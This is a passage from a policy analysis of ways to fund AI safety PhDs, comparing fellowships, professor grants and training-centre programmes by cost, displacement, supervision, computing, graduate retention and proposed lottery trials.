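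Romer's own figures show that the number of doctorates can grow quickly when foreign students are eligible. Between 1986 and 1995, annual doctorates in the natural sciences and engineering rose from about 12,500 to 19,000. Noncitizens' doctorates doubled from 4,500 to 9,000, while citizens' rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. A fellowship restricted to citizens can't draw on the group that accounted for most of this growth, so it may be more likely to go to people who would have done a doctorate anyway. Job prospects for new graduates generally worsened as the numbers rose, which again shows that an increase in doctorates need not produce an equal increase in research careers.

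### A larger stipend or more awards

Funders who support students directly also have to decide how much to pay each one. In *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2005) studied more than 200,000 people who applied for the NSF fellowship between 1952 and 2004. They estimated that a 10% higher stipend brought in 8% to 10% more applications.

The average measured skill of winners rose when fellowships were worth more and fell when NSF awarded more of them. One would expect the fall if NSF has to go further down its list to fill extra places. But Freeman and colleagues also found enough qualified applicants for NSF to award considerably more fellowships without greatly lowering the winners' measured skills.

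The 1,500 fellowships that NSF plans for 2027 would cost $238.5 million in total. Raising the stipend by 10% would add $11,100 to each three-year award, so the same budget would pay for about 1,400 fellows, roughly 100 fewer than planned. If the historical relationship still held, the higher stipend would attract 1,100 to 1,400 more applicants to a competition that would otherwise have 14,000.

More applications don't necessarily mean more scientists, because some of the extra applicants would already have been planning a doctorate and just found the fellowship more worth applying for. Freeman and his co-authors argue that higher stipends could also attract some potentially outstanding students who would otherwise choose other careers. Those students would add to the number of researchers, but we can't tell from the number of applications how many of them there are.

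Extra awards could also add researchers by reaching applicants just below the current cutoff. These applicants probably have fewer other offers than the top-ranked ones, so funding them may displace less money from other sources. A funder could test this by asking every applicant, before announcing the results, what support they would have without the award, and then following up with the unsuccessful ones a year later.

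## Which mechanism suits AI safety doctorates

A funder of AI safety research wants a thesis on safety that nobody would otherwise have written, not just an extra scientist, and ideally wants the graduate to stay in the field. Funders have tried fellowships, grants to professors and programme grants, but most of these schemes are new, and several have changed their terms or stopped taking applications.

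### Fellowships

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, created the closest equivalent to the NSF fellowship. Its Technical PhD Fellowships cover tuition and fees for five years and provide a $40,000 annual stipend in the US, UK and Canada, plus a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. Fellows must work on "existential safety", which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or another permanent catastrophe. Students already doing a doctorate can apply only if they would otherwise lack funding for this research.

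The Future of Life Institute (FLI) names 15 fellows, eight from the class of 2022 and seven from the next three classes combined. It took no applications in autumn 2026. According to FLI's *Fellowships*, the institute is reassessing the direction of all its fellowships, including those for postdocs, and has no date for reopening them. The results it lists are 15 papers, 11 of them from one laboratory, and one fellow who is now an assistant professor. It gives no completion rates or general figures on careers.

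Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, chose five classes of fellows between 2018 and 2022. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* describes support up to the fifth year of the doctorate, with tuition, a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research each year. The table combines the class announcements in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* with those in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. (Good Ventures is a foundation that helps to pay for the grants.)

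| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated cost | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1.245 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2.325 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2.3 million | Good Ventures |
| 2021 | More than 397 | 5, later 4 | $1.3 million, later $1.0 million | Good Ventures |
| 2022 | Not given | 11 | $1.84 million | Open Philanthropy |

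By the later figures, 40 fellows cost about $8.7 million, or $218,000 each. Five years of stipend and research money would cost $250,000 before tuition, so many fellows had probably started their doctorates before winning the fellowship. One member of the 2022 class was in his fifth year. FLI paid half the cost of five others in that class and counts all five among its own 15 fellows, so adding the two programmes' totals would count them twice. The announcements describe the winners' research plans but don't cover what became of earlier classes.

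The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a British charity, funds research on how AI systems deal with one another and with people. For 2026 it chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants, according to CAIF's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. All received budgets for conferences and computing. A few, ranked in the top 1% of applicants, also received money for living costs. This payment raised a student's existing stipend to $40,000 a year for up to three years, so someone with $25,000 would get another $15,000 a year.

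The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has dropped living stipends for 2027. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. Awards last one year, and fellows can apply to extend them. Applications close on 20 December 2026. FLI's programme is also paused, so a student starting in 2027 can't rely on any of these three fellowships for living costs.

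### Grants to professors and programmes

The largest recent scheme for professors is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funding totals £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. AISI had planned another round for summer 2026. According to its page *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, but other academic grants should follow.

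The UK AI Security Institute also has a Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The institute's *Grants* asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money.

Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic funder, invited proposals in 2026 for grants of two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, over one to three years. It prefers collaborations between several laboratories. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes its smaller pilot on detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models, which offers $300,000 to $1 million.

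Coefficient Giving also funds individual laboratories. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $615,000 for the University of Illinois to develop cryptographic proofs for AI audits, and a grant to a laboratory at UC Berkeley. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, describes a Coefficient Giving scheme that is open to graduate students and professors and starts with a 300-word application. These funders count projects rather than students, so their announcements don't show how many doctorates they support.

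The clearest example of a programme grant is the funding for the University of York's centre for safe AI. The centre is one of 12 AI training centres that shared £117 million of British government research funding, an average of £9.75 million each, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* lists a stipend of £20,780 a year, paid fees, and placements with some of the centre's more than 30 partners in industry, government and charities. The first students started in 2024/25 and would finish a four-year doctorate in 2028, so the centre has no completion rates yet.

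### Who can supervise the thesis

Safety fellows cluster in a few departments. Six of FLI's 15 are at UC Berkeley, with two each at Stanford and Cambridge. Two of Open Philanthropy's 11 fellows in 2022 worked with David Krueger at Cambridge, and two of CAIF's 14 in 2026 work with Jakob Foerster at Oxford. This clustering may reflect where strong students go as much as a shortage of advisers, since the Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions, which suggests that interest is much more widespread. But professors who are interested in safety may not know enough about it to supervise a thesis.

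If expert supervision is the bottleneck, paying for more students brings diminishing returns. Suppose an adviser has eight hours a week for individual supervision and eight students. Two more fellows would reduce each student's time from an hour to 48 minutes. A research grant, by contrast, can add supervision by paying for a postdoc who supervises students day to day. A programme grant can pair an expert with professors in neighbouring subjects, which also prepares those professors to supervise alone.

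Portable fellowships could ease the shortage if fellows joined less obvious advisers, but there is little sign of this so far. Outside money also displaced the most university funding at the largest research universities, according to Ehrenberg and colleagues.

### Changing what students work on

Many potential safety researchers already have funding for other AI work, often from an adviser's grant. Technology companies compete for the same people. For example, Google's charitable arm chose doctoral students in 38 countries for its 2026 class and gives them computing resources and mentors from Google (Rojas, 2026, *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research*).

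A funder can therefore add AI safety researchers without adding any doctorates. If, for example, it awards 20 fellowships, perhaps four of the winners would not otherwise have done a doctorate, seven would have worked on another topic and nine would have worked on safety anyway. The awards would then add four doctoral students to science as a whole and 11 to AI safety. Grant money freed by the other nine awards might add a few more, but advisers will probably spend it on whatever the grant was for.

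Existing fellowships partly account for this. FLI excludes current students who already have money for safety research. CAIF asks how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon anyway. Yet at least nine of its 14 fellows for 2026 were already doctoral students, and one held an NSF fellowship. Funding such students makes sense when the funder covers research expenses instead of a salary, if the money changes what the students do.

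At $7,600 a year, $350,000 would fund 46 student-years of small awards, ignoring equipment and events, or one five-year doctorate at the cost used in the earlier example of displacement. If one in nine of the students with small awards switched to safety because of the money, the awards would produce as many extra years of safety research as a full fellowship with no displacement. But a student on an adviser's grant may not be free to switch for $7,600. Small awards suit students who control their own time and lack only computing or contacts.

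### How closely to steer the topic

Funders also differ in how much they decide in advance. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a broad mandate to work out which research would be most valuable. FLI defines the field in detail and excludes work that mainly makes AI systems more capable, unless it forms part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. CAIF lets fellows depart from their original proposals as long as they stay within cooperative AI.

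Grants to professors give funders closer control. Schmidt Sciences judges proposals against a research agenda with three aims, including overseeing systems that outperform people. The UK AI Security Institute pays each month for work already done, subject to reports on agreed milestones (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

Close control helps when the funder knows which question matters and wants an answer soon, but in a young field the funder may not know. A doctoral student who finds after a year that the proposed method doesn't work should be able to drop it, and milestone payments give the adviser a reason to continue. Shibayama found that autonomy slows students at first but helps them later, which also counts against tight milestones. Some steering is still necessary, because students and professors have an incentive to relabel ordinary AI research as safety. A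 funder can address this by asking what people would learn from the research about a specific danger, then judging progress towards answering that question rather than adherence to the original plan.

### Computing

A student with only a stipend depends on whoever owns the computers. FLI's $10,000 fund comes to $2,000 a year over five years and also has to cover travel. Granted AI estimates that the AI company Anthropic spends about $60,000 on computing for each of its safety fellows over four months, which is about 90 times as much per month.

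Not every doctoral student needs $60,000 of computing. Theoretical work needs little, and researchers can do many experiments on small models. This uneven demand is a reason to pool the money. If a funder gives 20 fellows $10,000 each, those who work on theory may have money left while someone who wants to train a model has too little. A shared fund of $200,000 could give four students $35,000 each and leave $60,000 for the other 16.

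Grants to professors currently provide better access to computing than fellowships do. Schmidt Sciences offers either money for computing or time on its own machines, plus help from software engineers. The Alignment Project offers credits for cloud computing and for access to AI models. A fellowship funder could negotiate similar access for its fellows, which would make it easier for them to join an adviser with little equipment.

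### Graduates who leave

AI companies can pay far more than universities, including for work that has nothing to do with safety. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes four-month contracts worth $100,000 to $167,000 for researchers who help Anthropic's AI system reason about science, philosophy and other subjects. Most of the posts are for people with a doctorate. The lowest payment is two and a half times FLI's annual stipend.

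FLI asks its fellows to pledge to donate half their gross pay, including shares and bonuses, if within two years of the fellowship they join a company that is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI without pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples, and the pledge applies even to jobs on safety teams.

The pledge probably has more effect on who applies than on where graduates go. Half of $167,000 for four months' work is still $83,500, and a graduate can avoid donating by waiting two years. The pledge may also put off students who want to do safety research inside these companies. Whether that is a drawback depends on how the funder views such jobs. FLI considers them harmful on balance, while the Alignment Project accepts money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. York tells applicants that some of its industrial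 partners expect to offer jobs to graduates.

None of the three mechanisms requires graduates to stay in a field. In biomedicine, research assistants appear to enter research more often than fellows do, but this is weak evidence about AI, where companies do much of the research. A safety funder would need to track what graduates work on as well as who employs them. It could also fund people at the end of the doctorate, when a year of postdoctoral pay may affect their choice of job more than a stipend received five years earlier.

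### What each mechanism does best

A fellowship works best for a strong student whose preferred adviser knows enough to help but has no money for safety research. It lets the student start without waiting for the professor to win a grant. A private fellowship can also reach foreign students, whom NSF excludes. The main weakness is that, with 14 awards for 240 applicants, the winners are likely to include many who would have reached the same laboratory anyway.

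A grant to a professor suits an expert who has a good project and a clear need for students. The professor can judge applicants' skills more closely than a distant panel can, and the grant can pay for computing and experienced staff. But recent safety grants are poorly designed for doctorates. The Alignment Project recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, which would cover at most 40% of a five-year doctorate. Three years from Schmidt Sciences would cover 60%. AISI won't pay for training and expects teams to have the necessary skills already. Doctoral students can take part but can't lead a project unless the university employs them. If the lead researcher moves to another university, AISI ends the grant.

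Grant timing also makes recruitment difficult. Applicants to the first Alignment Project round pointed out that AISI wanted projects to start within two weeks of the funding decision, which left no time to hire anyone. Universities usually admit doctoral students once a year. A professor who wins a short grant in November will therefore find it easier to move a current student onto the project than to recruit a new one.

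The case for programme grants is strongest where the subject crosses departments. York takes students from fields including law, philosophy and computer science, and offers an introductory programming course to those who need it. Applicants don't need a supervisor or a research proposal at the first stage, so the centre can reach people who know nobody in the field. FLI applicants already need a research direction, and research assistants need a professor who wants to hire them.

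Training programmes are slow to produce graduates. The government announced York's award in 2023, and York's first students are unlikely to finish before 2028. A programme also commits several intakes of students to a theme that may become outdated. According to its *PhD programme*, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, led by King's College London with Imperial College London, focuses on symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules and facts that a computer can reason with. Such systems are easier to check than the large language models that now attract most safety funding. The centre's methods may prove useful for those models too, but a funder interested only in language models could not easily redirect a programme built around symbolic AI.

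### A five-year award when forecasts disagree

A student who takes up a full award in autumn 2027 will finish in about 2032. Forecasters in 2026 disagree widely about when AI systems will be able to do most expert work, with some expecting this before 2030 and others around the middle of the century. If the early forecasts are right, the student might still be writing the thesis when society makes the most important decisions about AI. The student could have nearly 20 years to do research after graduating if the late forecasts are right.

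The table shows how $350,000 might be spent from autumn 2027 if a doctoral student costs $70,000 a year and a four-month fellowship with a large computing budget costs $75,000. Granted AI gives $75,000 as a likely minimum for Anthropic's programme.

| Use of $350,000 | People supported | Years of work by autumn 2029 | Years of work by autumn 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One five-year doctorate | 1 | 2 | 5 |
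| The last two years of a doctorate | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Four-month fellowships | 4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Late-stage awards fund the same five years of research as a full doctorate, and all of it is done by 2029. The advantage is larger than the table suggests, because new students spend much of their first two years taking courses and learning the subject. Late-stage support can also be the better choice under a long forecast. It costs 40% as much per student, so it produces more safety careers per dollar if it changes a student's career more than 40% as often as a full award does.

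It is uncertain whether late-stage support leads to more safety research, because a fourth-year student has an adviser, a topic and half a thesis, and can't easily start again. This support is most promising for students whose existing work applies to safety, such as someone who studies why image classifiers fail and could extend the work to language models. If a student would have finished a safety thesis anyway, the award might help them finish sooner but adds little else.

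Short fellowships are a cheaper way to find out whether someone likes the field. *Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship Winter 2027* (Saeed, 2026) describes a ten-week research programme with a £10,000 stipend. Some people already go from short programmes to doctoral awards. At least three of CAIF's 14 fellows for 2026 had worked at MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. A person can learn in ten weeks that research doesn't suit them, which is much better than finding out in the third year of a doctorate. However, ten weeks is too short to learn how to choose a research problem and abandon bad ones.

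Another option is to shorten the doctorate. The US Energy Department plans fellowships for 100 doctoral students starting in 2027 and aims to cut the doctorate from six or seven years to four. According to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, the department will pay universities and hold them responsible if fellows don't finish on time, though students won't lose support. This gives universities a reason to help students finish, but also to choose predictable topics and reject students with unusual backgrounds.

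A funder that is unsure about timing could make fewer five-year awards and spend the rest of its budget on late-stage and short awards. Making every fellowship a one-year renewable award would be a worse compromise, because it would protect the funder from changes in the field by passing the risk to students. Students may be reluctant to leave an adviser or try a difficult problem if their funding could end within a year. A five-year stipend that lets the student change topic within safety gives the funder less control over its budget but more ability to respond to new developments in AI.

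### Three common situations

A portable fellowship is the best way to fund a second-year student who has an idea for a safety thesis and an adviser willing to supervise it, but who earns her stipend on a grant for medical imaging. Her obstacle is the work she owes to the grant. The funder doesn't need to pay for her whole doctorate, and three years at $70,000 a year would cost $210,000. The funder should ask whether the department would support the new topic without the fellowship, and what the adviser plans to do with the grant money that no longer pays her stipend.

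An adviser's willingness to supervise safety research may not be enough. If the adviser has never worked on safety, the funder should require a second adviser who has, perhaps at another university, and pay for some of that person's time. If the student already has a university fellowship and can choose her own topic, a few thousand dollars for computing and conferences may help as much as a second stipend.

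A well-known safety researcher may instead be turning away good applicants because he has no places. The funder first has to find out what limits the number of places. If he has time to supervise another student but no money, the funder should pay for one in his laboratory and commit to the whole doctorate, not just the two or three years that most safety grants last. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* describes a similar arrangement, in which a company pays for one doctoral student in a University of Virginia laboratory that works on AI safety.

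The professor could choose the student and the first project, and the award could become portable after the first year. He would still be able to hire someone he wanted, and she would not lose her income if they fell out. He might object that another laboratory could benefit from his work in training her. The funder could address this by promising to pay for a replacement if a student left.

If the professor is short of time, another student will add to the shortage. The money would do more good paying for a postdoc who could supervise, or for someone to take over part of the professor's teaching. If the department limits how many students the professor can admit, a larger grant would not raise the limit, so the funder needs an agreement with the department.

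In the third case, a department has five professors interested in safety, two of whom have published on it. Separate fellowships could support students there, but each student might be the only safety researcher in their group. A programme grant could pay for a shared course, joint supervision and a weekly seminar. Losing one of the professors to industry would also disrupt it less.

A full training centre would be premature with two experts and no graduates. The funder could start with three annual intakes of four students. Twelve doctorates at $350,000 each would cost $4.2 million over seven years, plus the course and visiting supervisors. Before the third intake, the funder could check whether the other three professors had become active supervisors and whether students from different groups worked together. If not, it could stop recruiting, keep funding the eight students already enrolled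 and put the remaining $1.4 million into portable awards.

The five professors might also be more interested in new money than in safety. A cheap way to test this is to fund one shared course and a few student projects for a year before offering any doctoral places. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme to find ways to bring new talent into the field, which could suit this trial.

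### Testing the choice with a lottery

Funders could learn much more from the competitions they already run. Reviewers usually agree on a few outstanding applicants and on many who should not win, but the applicants in between are too close to rank with confidence. A funder with 20 fellowships could give ten to the clear winners and award the other ten by lottery among the next 20 applicants.

The winners and losers of the draw would differ only by chance, so the funder would not need matching or a review-score cutoff to remove selection bias. Before the draw, it should ask all 20 what they would work on without the award. Afterwards, it should follow everyone and compare the two groups as drawn, even if a winner declines or a loser finds another fellowship, because leaving those people out would reintroduce selection bias.

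Ten people in each group is far too few to detect a realistic effect. For an outcome that people either reach or don't, such as working on safety two years later, the approximate number needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p is the share who reach the outcome with the award and q is the share who reach it without it. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

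| Outcome | Without the award | With the award | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on safety two years later, large effect | 50% | 70% | About 90 |
| Works on safety two years later, smaller effect | 50% | 60% | About 385 |
| Completes the doctorate, effect as estimated for NSF fellows | 82% | 84.5% | About 3,500 |

No safety funder could measure the effect on completion this way. Funders could measure a large effect on research topic, but only if several pooled their draws or one continued for about nine years. Supporting 90 winners would cost $31.5 million for full doctorates or $12.6 million for two years each. Most of this would be money the funders planned to spend anyway.

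Small awards are much easier to test. Their effect is probably smaller, so a funder might need 385 winners, but at $7,600 each the awards would cost $2.9 million in total. CAIF had 240 applicants for its 2026 round, so even this trial would need several years or several partners.

A second draw could compare the mechanisms. Students and advisers would apply together and agree to accept either form of funding. Half the winning pairs, chosen at random, would get a portable fellowship for the student, and the other half would get the same amount through an assistantship on the adviser's grant. The funder would then compare how often students changed adviser, how much supervision they received and whether their topics moved away from the adviser's other work. Readers who didn't know how each student was paid could judge whether the students' papers addressed a serious safety problem. Pairs who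 apply together presumably get on well, so the trial would understate the value of portability for students who need to escape a bad adviser.

Funders could also use a lottery to choose among professors' grant proposals near the cutoff. AISI rejected 41 of the 101 projects it shortlisted for the Alignment Project, and some of them were probably close to it. A lottery would show whether a grant leads a laboratory to take on more doctoral students in safety or just pays for those it already has.

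A student who wins the draw may share computing or ideas with a colleague in the same laboratory who lost. The simplest solution is to enter students from each laboratory as a group.
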